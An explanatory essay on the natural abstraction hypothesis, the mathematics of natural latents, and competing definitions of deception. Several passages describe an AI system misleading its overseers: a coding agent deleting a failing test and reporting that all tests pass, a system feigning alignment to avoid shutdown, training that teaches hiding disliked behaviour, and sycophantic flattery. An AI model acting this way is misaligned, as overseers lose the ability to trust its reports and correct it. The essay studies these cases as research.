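# Whether deception and an AI system's own goals are natural abstractions

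## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that very different minds, whether human, animal or artificial, will end up summarising the world in mostly the same way, because the world itself makes some summaries more useful than others. An abstraction, in this usage, is a summary of a system that drops most of its detail and keeps what is useful for prediction. For example, a mouse running from a cat has most of what it needs if it tracks the cat's position and direction. It can ignore the movement of each hair in the cat's coat, because noise swamps the effects of those movements before they reach the mouse in any form it could predict. A robot with a camera, programmed to stay out of the cat's way, would do well to track the same two things. A natural abstraction is one that, like the cat's position, a wide range of minds would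 come to use.

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), proposed the hypothesis and set it out in April 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He wanted to address a practical difficulty in telling a machine what people want. People care about trees, cars and other people, not the states of particles, so anyone specifying their wishes has to refer to these high-level things. If the machine divides the world into different things, the terms in the specification won't correspond to anything it represents. Shared concepts would also help researchers interpret the inside of a neural network, because they could expect to find something there that corresponds to a tree.

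### Three claims and some finer ones

Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away can be summarized with far fewer numbers than it takes to describe the whole system. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but one number, its angle of rotation, summarizes everything about it that affects the rest of the gearbox. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

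He regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. One could simulate a realistic system in detail, compute which information survives at a distance, and check whether there is little of it and whether a human recognises it. He thought convergence was closer to a mathematical question, to be answered by theorems about which minds learn which abstractions in which environments, though he expected that experiments would have to show which theorems to look for. In 2021 he thought the tools for such tests were missing. Much of the later work was theoretical. *The Plan*, in its 2025 update, describes 2023 and 2024 as mostly devoted to natural latents, a mathematical account of when two minds can share a concept. Evidence from neural networks has come largely from outside this work, including a few studies, described in Quanta Magazine (2026), where more powerful models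 seemed to represent things more similarly than weaker ones did.

Convergence combines several claims, which later commentators separated. One is that each mind learns some subset of a common set of abstractions. One observer of the gear may track its speed and another its temperature, but nobody tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom.

The stock of concepts also has to be roughly discrete. Let ω be the gear's rotational velocity and T its temperature. A mind could in principle track only the mixture ω^α·T^β instead of ω and T separately, and varying the numbers α and β smoothly gives a continuous range of slightly different concepts. If minds were scattered across that range, hardly any two would use the same concept. According to the hypothesis, they settle on ω and T themselves, with only slight variation.

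The hypothesis also claims learnability, meaning that a sufficiently general mind can learn any natural abstraction once it needs it. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they acquire one within minutes of standing in it. Without learnability, an AI system could use natural abstractions that no human would ever understand, so this part of the hypothesis matters most for systems far more capable than people. Even Wentworth allows an exception for systems with so much hardware that some of their concepts would not fit into a human brain. Finally, the minds that the hypothesis covers must include both humans and machine-learning models, which does not follow from the other claims.

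It is not entirely clear which other minds the hypothesis covers. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from May 2022, Daniel Filan asked what counted as "a lot" of agents, and Wentworth answered that the mathematics did not yet address the question. By 2023 his working answer was distributed systems that arise from local selection pressures. These include brains, which evolution changes in small steps, and neural networks, which training also changes in small steps. Because the scope is vague, a defender can always respond to two minds that don't share a concept by saying that the hypothesis was only ever about most minds.

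Not every human word has to name a natural abstraction. In the same interview, Wentworth granted that people sometimes miss the natural boundaries. He said one sign of this is that speakers who use the word keep confusing one another, because no two of them have quite the same concept. A word can have borderline cases and still name a natural abstraction. Whales are at the edge of the fish cluster and also belong with the mammals, but both clusters are still good ones. "Deception" may be like "fish", with a clear centre and some borderline cases, or it may cover several things with little in common.

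### Why different minds might converge

The argument for convergence starts with what an observer can still know about a system from a distance. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, each collision roughly doubles any error in an observer's estimate of a ball's direction. After ten collisions the error has grown about a thousandfold, and soon the observer knows nothing about where in the box any particular ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box don't change. Physicists use these quantities to predict the behaviour of a gas, and a physicist from another planet whose instruments had limited precision would be left with the same ones.

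Wentworth generalised the point in what he calls the telephone theorem. The theorem concerns a system surrounded by nested shells, where anything inside a shell can influence the outside only through that shell. If X₀ is the state of the system and Xₜ is the state of the t-th shell, the mutual information I(X₀; Xₜ) measures how much one learns about the system by looking at the shell. It can never rise from one shell to the next, and it cannot fall below zero, so it has to level off. From then on, any information about the system that has not already been lost must pass from shell to shell with almost no loss.

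This is a real result, but it is narrower than the hypothesis. It describes the limit of unbounded distance, while most concepts involve information that matters only at intermediate distances. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone standing beside the machine but not to anyone in another galaxy. The theorem also does not guarantee that the amount of surviving information is small, as abstractability requires. That has to be checked empirically, and the examples are encouraging.

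Two minds far from the same cat, then, have roughly the same information available about it. They also have similar uses for that information, since a mind can change something far away only through influences that carry that far. Wentworth adds an argument from how quickly children learn words. An image of n bits can take 2ⁿ different values, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible ways of dividing images into apples and non-apples, and finding the right one by elimination would take about 2ⁿ labelled examples. He puts n at around a million. Babies manage with one or two apples, so they must already have a strong sense of what kind of thing gets a name. This is good evidence for convergence among humans but much weaker evidence about minds in general, because babies and the adults who teach them have the same kind of brain.

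Some people dispute that convergence extends further. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes that a wide range of systems would arrive at the same summaries at all. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, basically rejects the hypothesis. He thinks Yudkowsky expects AI systems to have an ontology (the concepts a mind uses to model the world) that is alien to ours, at least where it matters. When Wentworth changes this one assumption in his own picture of AI, it looks to him much like Yudkowsky's, which is far bleaker.

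A more moderate rival, the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, appeared in May 2026. It compares the formation of concepts to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins look alike because both had to move fast through water, but squid, which have no spine, met a similar problem with a quite different body. Likewise, learners with similar data and similar pressures would form similar concepts, but the agreement could break when the architecture changes or when something optimises hard against it. The post's main example is image classifiers, which agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples but can confidently report a toaster after a change to the pixels that a person barely notices. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on the same image at several resolutions at once, and the changes that still fooled these classifiers made sense to people. For example, the attack made an elephant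 pass for a dinosaur by turning it green and adding spikes. So the classifiers could learn a human-like concept, but this depended on a detail of their design.

One commenter on the post replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are close to universal anyway. That may be right for the concept of an apple, but it is less obvious for a concept such as deceit, whose usefulness depends on other minds to deceive.

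### Shared concepts are not shared values

The hypothesis covers the concepts a system uses but not its goals. Two chess players can understand the board through the same concepts, such as material advantage and king safety, and want opposite results. If the hypothesis is true, an AI system will probably understand what people mean by harm or honesty, but we can't infer from this whether it will avoid harm or be honest.

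The shared understanding can even make matters worse, because an accurate model of human wishes is as useful for pretending to serve them as for serving them. Suppose that training rewards some behaviour when the humans in charge fail to notice it and penalises it when they do. The system then has a strong incentive to learn that people dislike the behaviour, since knowing this helps it judge when to hide what it is doing. It need not come to dislike the behaviour itself.

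Wentworth makes a related distinction between the things people care about and human values themselves. He thinks the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are very likely natural abstractions. Others had quoted him as about 70% confident that AI systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. In a comment on a December 2021 essay that repeated the figure, he explained that the 70% had been his confidence that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions. He had since raised it to at least 85%. He has called himself agnostic about whether human values themselves are natural abstractions, and he names the differences between distant cultures as the main kind of argument against. Niceness and cooperation seem to him better candidates, though perhaps only in an environment made up mainly of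 human minds.

That last qualification points to two ways a concept can be natural. Any civilisation would probably have the concept of a sphere. Hardly any would think of the exact shape of a human body unprompted, but one that dealt regularly with humans would soon need a shorthand for it. An AI system that learns from human text and works for human users deals regularly with humans, so a concept of the second kind may be enough for most purposes. It would be less reliable, though, because it would last only as long as those dealings.

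### Three questions about deception

An AI system often has those dealings with an overseer, meaning whoever trains, monitors or corrects it (this can be another AI system). An overseer has most reason to fear strategic deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief in someone, as a means to an end, in a way that depends on what they believe. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test and then tells its overseer that the program passes all its tests. We can ask three different questions about this case, and answering one does not answer the others.

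An agent that has the concept of deception can tell a lie from an honest mistake in a story or in another agent's records. The hypothesis is most likely to hold for this ability, because language models learn from text in which people constantly lie, get caught and accuse one another. By the chess argument, though, an agent's having the concept is not very reassuring.

The agent's own deceit on this occasion may or may not be a variable that others could find and share. The deleted test may leave traces in the report, in the file history, and in the agent's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. If the traces agree, people who start from different ones can discover the same fact. But the agent may have tidied up the files, and even if it understands well what a lie is, the network may contain no compact quantity that separates its deceitful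 runs from its honest ones. Researchers look for such a quantity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. A probe that picks out lies told by fictional characters may detect the concept of lying but not the agent's own deceit.

Information can also be present in a system without being feasible to extract. Some cryptographic functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so the output contains all the information in the input but can't be used to recover it. Two minds could share information in that sense and still not understand each other.

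It is unclear whether the agent's goals are a variable of this sort. Wentworth counts an agent as an abstraction, and gives the bacterium *E. coli* as an example. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This behavior comes from small chemical groups attaching to the cell's proteins and coming off again, but biologists can understand much of it by thinking of the bacterium as trying to reach the sugar. Whether a comparably short description fits the coding agent is an open question. A single goal might account for what it does across thousands of tasks, or it might have a collection of habits that no goal sums up. An overseer could discover the deleted test and still not know whether the agent was pursuing a better score, less work or nothing in particular.

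## The mathematical conditions for a concept to be shared

Two people can make exactly the same predictions about the world and explain them with quite different concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem well known, and it is a difficulty for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Even if an AI system predicts everything its overseer predicts, its model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the overseer means by a tree or a lie. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when such a correspondence is guaranteed.

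Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models include at least two observables, X₁ and X₂, which both agents can see and predict, such as two photographs of the same bicycle. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of the observables' values. To explain why X₁ and X₂ are related, each also uses a latent variable, a quantity in the model that nobody observes directly. Their latent variables may have nothing obvious in common. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out the value of hers.

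### Mediation and redundancy

Their answer needs two conditions. A latent variable L satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once L is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L)

In other words, L already contains everything that X₁ could reveal about X₂. This only has to be true in the agent's own model.

L satisfies redundancy if either observable alone determines it, so that L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, the color of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph that show its frame, since any one of them shows the color. A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

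*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal introduction to the idea, gives an example. One person draws random green and purple lines and sends only the green ones to a friend, who adds random purple lines of their own. The green lines are visible in both pictures, so they are redundant. The pictures share nothing else, so once you know the green lines, seeing one picture doesn't help you guess the purple lines in the other. This means the green lines also mediate between the pictures.

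Real cases are rarely this clean, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a variable falls short. They do this with entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty. If a variable takes its possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The result of a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If you are 99% sure of the result, about 0.08 bits are left, and if you are certain, none are left. The conditional entropy H(L | X₁) is the uncertainty about L that remains, on average, after someone has seen X₁. L is approximately redundant if H(L | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each observable Xᵢ, where ε is a small number of bits. The error in mediation is the number of bits of information that X₁ still gives about X₂ once L is known.

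The standard physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of two small regions some distance apart, down to the motion of every molecule. You can estimate the temperature very precisely from either region alone, and the two estimates nearly always agree. Collisions scramble everything else, so once you know the temperature, knowing X₁ gives you practically no further information about X₂. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

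Other summaries of the gas satisfy only one condition. The exact state of the left-hand region mediates trivially, because someone who knows it has nothing more to learn from that region, but nobody could work it out from the right-hand region. One can tell from either region whether the gas is warmer than 20°C, except in borderline cases. But this fact doesn't mediate, because a thermometer on the left would still improve one's prediction of the exact temperature on the right.

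Some pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. Suppose two unreliable witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, each is equally likely to say yes or no, and they agree three times out of four. Only a constant can be worked out with certainty from each answer separately, and a constant doesn't explain why the witnesses tend to agree. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if some feature always has the same value in both observables and knowing that value makes them independent.

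### The two theorems

Theorem 1 connects the two conditions. If a variable M mediates between the observables and a variable R is redundant across them, then M determines R. One can compute R from either X₁ or X₂, and the two answers always agree. But X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is known, so the two answers are independent too. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so R has only one possible value once M is known.

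The theorem survives small errors. With two observables, if mediation holds to within ε_med bits and redundancy to within ε_red bits, then

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

A natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains all its information. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines all other redundant variables. If Alice and Bob both have a natural latent over the same observables, each latent determines the other, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

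Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observables, and both of their latent variables mediate. By Theorem 2, Alice can then guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half is Theorem 1, with Bob's latent variable as the mediator and Alice's as the redundant variable. For the "only if" half, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent variable, which is allowed because X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent variable is a function of Bob's even in this case, one must be able to work out Alice's from X₁ alone. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so one must be able to work out Alice's latent variable from either X₁ or X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

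The theorem has to assume that Alice's latent variable mediates. Otherwise she could pick a constant, which is a function of any latent variable Bob might have but is useless as a concept.

This guarantee covers the worst case. If Alice's latent variable isn't natural, it may still match Bob's, perhaps because they learned from the same data, but she can't count on it. The guarantee is also one-way, so Bob's latent variable may contain much that Alice's does not, which is why the theorem is interesting for minds more capable than ours.

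### A coin and a die

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example of Theorem 1. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables. The bias mediates between them exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The median is approximately redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches.

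The batches disagree mainly when the coin is almost fair. A thousand flips measure the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the winner is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This band covers about 6% of the possible biases, and within it the uncertainty about the winner is up to 1 bit. The average uncertainty should therefore be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. The mediation error is zero, so by Theorem 1 the bias determines the majority result to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

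That error is small enough that, by a standard inequality, someone who knew the bias could name the winner correctly at least 94% of the time. The bound can also be tightened. Carol takes the majority from the first batch, so that batch determines it exactly and only the second batch contributes error. Tracking the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

A coin's bias is a better candidate for a natural latent than the majority result of its flips. The majority result is not a natural latent because it is the same for a coin that landed heads 900 times and one that landed heads 510 times, even though we would make very different predictions about their next batches. Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a die of unknown bias, rolled 1,000 times. The rolls are independent given the bias, and any 999 of them yield nearly the same estimate of it. But a single roll reveals very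 little about the bias, and Wentworth and Lorell's error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. So they suggest treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other, since each half is enough for a good estimate.

The die also illustrates a distinction that Wentworth and Lorell do not draw, between a category's general properties and the value of one hidden instance. Suppose the die shows a six half the time and each other number a tenth of the time. After thousands of rolls, Alice and Bob both know this. Someone then rolls the die under a cup. Alice and Bob will both guess six, with a 50% chance of being wrong. About 2.2 bits of uncertainty remain, compared with 2.6 for a fair die. Another thousand rolls wouldn't help, because once the bias is known, the other rolls carry no information about the one under the cup.

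The hidden roll could still be a natural latent, but only over different observables, the traces it left. For example, a camera might have filmed it through a glass table, and a second person might have lifted the cup and written the number down. If the roll left only one trace or none, it fails the redundancy condition, however well everyone understands the die.

A category such as dogs or lies is like the bias of a die, which can be learned from many rolls. Many instances of a category reveal what its members have in common, so people who have met different instances can arrive at the same concept. Whether a particular agent is lying now, or what goal it is concealing, is more like the result of a single roll hidden under a cup, which other rolls don't reveal.

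### Approximate summaries and a failed proof

The bias of a die doesn't quite fit the strict definition of redundancy, because no finite number of rolls reveals every decimal place. One could round the bias, or use a weaker condition from Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work: someone who has seen X₁ learns almost nothing more about L from X₂, and vice versa. They call a latent variable that satisfies mediation and this weaker condition a stochastic natural latent, and one that satisfies mediation and strict redundancy a deterministic natural latent. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" as having a conditional entropy close to zero, as in the theorems above.

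Theorem 2 concerns deterministic natural latents, so it would apply more widely if every stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one that was nearly as good. An August 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, announced a proof of this in which the errors grew at most ninefold, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a false step in it. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, repaired that step by switching to a different measure of error. He was unsure whether it was the right measure, and the full claim stayed open. The mistake did not affect Theorems 1 and 2, whose proofs don't rely on the false step.

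In August 2026 Lorell published a proof of the full claim for two observables with finitely many values. He produced it with the help of language models, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verified it. The proof also worked for a version of the conjecture that another researcher had independently written in Lean, so it is unlikely that the models proved an easier statement by mistake.

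The result guarantees a deterministic natural latent whose total error is at most C times the total error of any stochastic one. In the first version, C was 1,771. For a stochastic natural latent with a total error of 0.01 bits, that allows an error of almost 18 bits, which is too large to be useful for a variable that holds only a few bits. Others soon reduced C to 96, which lowers the allowed error to just under 1 bit. Numerical searches suggest that the true constant is close to 2. If so, the allowed error would be about 0.02 bits, and Theorem 2 would apply to quantities like the bias of a die with little added error.

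*Condensation* introduces Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, a rival theory with much the same aims. It gives criteria for how a mind should choose among models with different latent variables, and theorems about when two agents who meet those criteria will end up with the same latent variables.

### How exact the agreement must be

Theorem 2 assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observables. Small errors in mediation or redundancy have only a limited effect on the result, but Wentworth has acknowledged that the theorems don't always hold when the agreement is only approximate. This is a serious gap, because no human and AI system will ever assign exactly the same probabilities to everything they both observe.

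*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* sets out a version of the argument that replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs, which may be part of the answer. In this version, information counts as shared if a short program can extract it from either set of data. According to Wentworth, this version tolerates approximate agreement. However, there is no general method for calculating the length of the shortest program, so it is harder to apply to an actual pair of minds.

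One reader of the 2025 paper suggested a use for the theorems. Suppose a human and an AI system start with the same predictions about some future observations. The human cares about a variable that is redundant across those observations, and the AI system has a latent variable that mediates between them. The AI system then learns more. In principle, the human could work out their variable from the AI system's latent variable, without making the observations themselves. Wentworth agreed, but he expected this kind of learning to run into the problem with approximate agreement. The same reader noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine even approximately, in which case the human's variable wouldn't be redundant.

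### Choosing the variables

Both conditions depend on how one divides the world into X₁ and X₂. Critics of Wentworth's earlier work gave the example of two particles on a line that are always either both to the left of zero or both to the right. If the observables are the two positions, the side is redundant because either position reveals it. But one can describe the same system just as completely by its center of mass and the displacement between the particles. The center of mass still reveals the side, but the displacement doesn't, so the side is no longer redundant. Physicists use both descriptions, and neither is obviously the right one.

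Wentworth replied that physics does supply a preferred division, because causes act locally. Using variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space would make little sense, and an agent doesn't perceive the world in that form. People can still describe each patch in different ways, but re-encoding X₁ and X₂ separately, without losing information, doesn't change which latent variables satisfy the conditions.

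One critic was not convinced. He thought the center of mass of many particles was a reasonable variable, and he pointed out that many small local changes of description, applied in sequence to overlapping regions, can add up to a change that mixes everything. Wentworth's position has some support from physics. A researcher in quantum mechanics who looks for quantities that many separate systems record redundantly said that his field faces the same problem and that several people there also use locality to solve it.

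For two regions of a gas, or two photographs, I find no practical difficulty in Wentworth's answer.

The division is less obvious inside a neural network, where each layer mixes the numbers from the layer before. It is also unclear how to divide the evidence for some everyday concepts. One commenter asked about the number three. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are on the floor of a room, you can't tell from any one of them that there are three things.

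### Information that nobody can use

Even where the theorems apply, they guarantee only that a translation exists, and finding or computing it may be infeasible. The critics' example was a one-way permutation, one of the practically irreversible cryptographic functions mentioned earlier. Suppose Alice's latent variable is L, and Bob stores only the result of applying such a permutation to L. His version mediates as well as hers, and hers is a function of his, as Theorem 2 requires. But Alice has no practical way to recover L from Bob's version.

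Wentworth agreed entirely with this objection. In 2023 he said that how minds encode their abstractions had been his main topic for the previous month and would probably remain so. But the 2025 theorems still concern only the amount of information. They don't specify whether Bob stores Alice's concept in one number or spreads it over a million, or how hard it would be to find.

Theorem 2 does not show that different minds will converge on the same concepts, because Bob need not have formed the concept at all. In the argument for the "only if" half of the theorem, he uses X₁ itself as his latent variable. If X₁ is a photograph of a bicycle, Bob has memorized the photograph, and the bicycle's color is a function of what he remembers only because it is a function of the photograph.

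Wentworth and Lorell give a separate, more tentative argument for convergence. A system that must predict one observable from another, but can pass only limited information between them, benefits from keeping the smallest mediator. A system that must cope with missing or wrong inputs benefits from tracking whatever is redundant across its inputs. A natural latent, where one exists, serves both purposes. This plausibly explains why real minds would do more than memorize, but it is an expectation about how they learn, not a theorem, so it has to be tested on actual systems.

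## Deception as a category of behaviour

People can learn what deception is from examples only if the examples have something in common, as rolls of a die share the die's bias. A con artist, a firefly and a poker player can all lead others into harmful mistakes, but a mind without the word "deception" might have no reason to group them.

Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have each defined deception for their own purposes. Comparing their definitions is a rough test of whether the category depends on the observer.

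### Four definitions

Philosophers usually start from human speech and distinguish lying from deceiving. On the traditional definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), you lie if you tell another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. You deceive if you intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Deception therefore has to succeed, while a lie doesn't have to be believed. You can also deceive without words, for example by packing a bag so that a thief wrongly believes you are going on holiday.

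A person can even lie by saying something true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there, and the guards catch him. The prisoner lied without deceiving anyone about where his comrade was.

Philosophers dispute nearly every part of the definition of deceiving. Some include helping someone keep a false belief they already have. Others include preventing someone from learning a truth, for example by hiding a section of the newspaper, though critics answer that this leaves the person ignorant rather than mistaken. Some do not require intention, so a person can deceive someone through an honest mistake.

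Biologists can't define deception by intention, because many of the animals they study don't have intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* flash the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. On the usual biological definition, which Artiga and Paternotte (2017) summarise in *Deception*, a signal is deceptive if it carries false information, benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Biologists usually measure benefit and harm by their effects on survival and reproduction. The sender's benefit separates deception from error, as intention does for philosophers. A firefly that flashed the wrong signal by accident would gain nothing, and the habit would not spread.

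The philosopher Brian Skyrms made this definition more exact. Let P(q) be the receiver's probability that the world is in state q, and P(q | m) the probability after receiving message m. The information that m carries about q is

I(m, q) = log₂ (P(q | m) / P(q))

A message that doubles the probability of q, for example, carries 1 bit of information about q, and one that leaves the probability unchanged carries 0. A message carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other. It is deceptive if the sender also systematically does better, and the receiver worse, than if the receiver had responded in the best way to the actual state.

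Biologists don't fully agree on what counts as deception. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* requires that the deceiver benefit, but not that the receiver lose. Artiga and Paternotte require neither, and note that some deception involves no signal, as when a fish in Lake Malawi plays dead and attacks the scavengers that come to feed on it. They propose that a trait is deceptive if its function, roughly the effect that explains why it persists, is to misinform. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Krstić (2025) defends a functional account for people as well. On this view, people can deceive without intending to, but never by accident.

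Whether artificial agents have beliefs and intentions is contentious, so Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) first tried to describe deception without them in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*. They imagine an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned with a human or not. It gains 1 point for acting according to its type and loses 1 point otherwise. It also gains 10 points if the human leaves it on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. The human wants to shut down only an unaligned system but can't see which type it is. If the human shuts down any system that doesn't help, an unaligned system gets 9 points by helping and −9 by showing its type, so it helps.

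On their definition, the system has an incentive to deceive the human about its type if two things hold. Its behaviour must influence the human's decision in a way that it could not if the human saw the type directly, and the human must act differently than they would if they saw it. This definition is broad enough to cover omissions, and even cases where an AI system keeps people from information that it doesn't have itself.

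A later version brings back belief and intention but defines both by behaviour. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. We can test for intent by supposing that the outcome would happen anyway. If the agent would then be willing to switch to the alternative, it intended the outcome.

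The example is a small war game between S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. S knows which, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. T sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. If T attacks when S retreats but not when S defends, a weak S gets 2 points by defending and only 1 by retreating. So S always defends, and T never attacks.

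When S is weak, defending meets all three conditions. T acts as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. If T were never going to attack, S would switch to the honest policy of retreating when weak, because that would raise its average score from 2.9 to 3. So S was defending in order to influence T. S also does not believe that it is strong. Oddly, by this definition, it doesn't believe that it is weak either, because it would act the same in both cases.

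The definition is precise enough for a program to apply. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks every possible setting of a game, and used it while training agents on two small games. The agents learned the best policy that wasn't deceptive. However, the program had access to the whole game, both agents' policies and a known honest policy to compare with, and nobody has all of these for a language model talking to its users.

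Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, offers a definition of strategic deception meant for such models in *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023). Strategic deception is trying to systematically give another entity a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, even if the attempt fails. A pathological liar who tells many people incoherent lies does not qualify. Apollo prefers "in order to" over "intentionally" because it thinks the former is much easier to establish in practice. It treats strategic deception as a matter of degree, since deceit can be more or less consistent and well planned.

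### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies these definitions to five cases, assuming in each that the target acts on a falsehood. The biological column uses the usual definition, which requires both gain and loss, and the causal games column uses the later version.

| Case | Traditional philosophical definition | Usual biological definition | Causal games | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
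| A firefly mimics another species' mating signal | No | Yes | Yes, if evolution counts as adapting a policy | Probably not |
| A poker player bluffs and the opponent folds | Yes, if the opponent believes the bluff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A speaker chooses a true statement in order to mislead | Yes | Yes, unless the signal must be literally false | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot flatters a user with a false answer | Only if it intends to mislead | Probably | Depends on why it flatters | Only if it serves a goal |
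| A speaker sincerely says something false | No | Only if such statements systematically pay | No | No |

The firefly is a standard example of deception in biology, but on the traditional philosophical definition it deceives nobody, and it can be a borderline case even within biology. A blog post, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, gives a numerical version. A male approaches a patch of forest that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing. If only mates flash, a flash makes him certain that there is a mate. When the first predator copies the signal, his probability that there is a predator falls from 1/6 to 0, even though one is there.

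But suppose the males adapt and now expect predators to flash too. A flash then indicates a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. When a predator flashes, the probability the male assigns to a predator doubles, which brings him closer to the truth. If deceiving means lowering the receiver's probability of the truth, the predator is no longer deceiving him. The post quotes the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, who accept this conclusion.

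By Skyrms's measure, the predator's flash still carries misinformation, because it also doubles the male's probability of a mate, which amounts to 1 bit. This fits the male's behaviour better, since he approaches in the hope of finding a mate. But the measure isn't sufficient. If an honest companion could tell him only that the patch wasn't empty, his probabilities would move to the same values, 2/3 and 1/3. Distinguishing the companion from the predator also requires knowing who gains when the male flies closer.

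The two formal definitions also disagree about the war game, the causal definition's main example of deception. The game is much like a bluff, because a weak player acts strong to keep the other from attacking. But S defends whether it is strong or weak, so T learns nothing from the defence and still thinks S is strong with probability 0.9, as it did before. By Skyrms's measure, the defence carries 0 bits of information and therefore no misinformation, so it can't be deceptive. The definitions agree about an ordinary poker player, who bets more often with good hands than with bad ones, so that a bet does change the opponent's probabilities.

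The traditional definition applies less clearly to poker. An opponent may fold because a strong hand is likely enough, without believing outright that the player has one. Players also expect bluffs. The philosopher Thomas Carson discusses two cynical negotiators, each of whom knows that the other routinely misstates his limits. Carson argues that if one falsely says he can go no higher, he isn't lying, because in that setting he doesn't guarantee that what he says is true. Others disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes no settled answer.

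The definitions disagree less about true but misleading statements. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. On the traditional definition, Mary isn't lying, but she has deceived John if he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino. Most of the other definitions also count this as deception, because they depend on the effect on John, not on the wording. An overseer who checked only whether an AI system's statements were true would miss this kind of deception.

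The sycophantic answer is the hardest of the five to classify. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their business plan is sound, and the chatbot says yes because training has rewarded agreement. If reward is treated as the equivalent of survival and reproduction, the answer probably meets the biological definition, since the chatbot gains and the user loses. Under the functional definition, the result depends on why training rewarded agreement. If human raters rewarded it whether or not the user was right, the answer's function is to please, and misleading the user is a side effect. If agreement earned reward because it kept users from noticing faults, its function is to mislead. Under the causal framework, the result depends on whether the chatbot would have answered honestly if the user was going to approve of the answer anyway.

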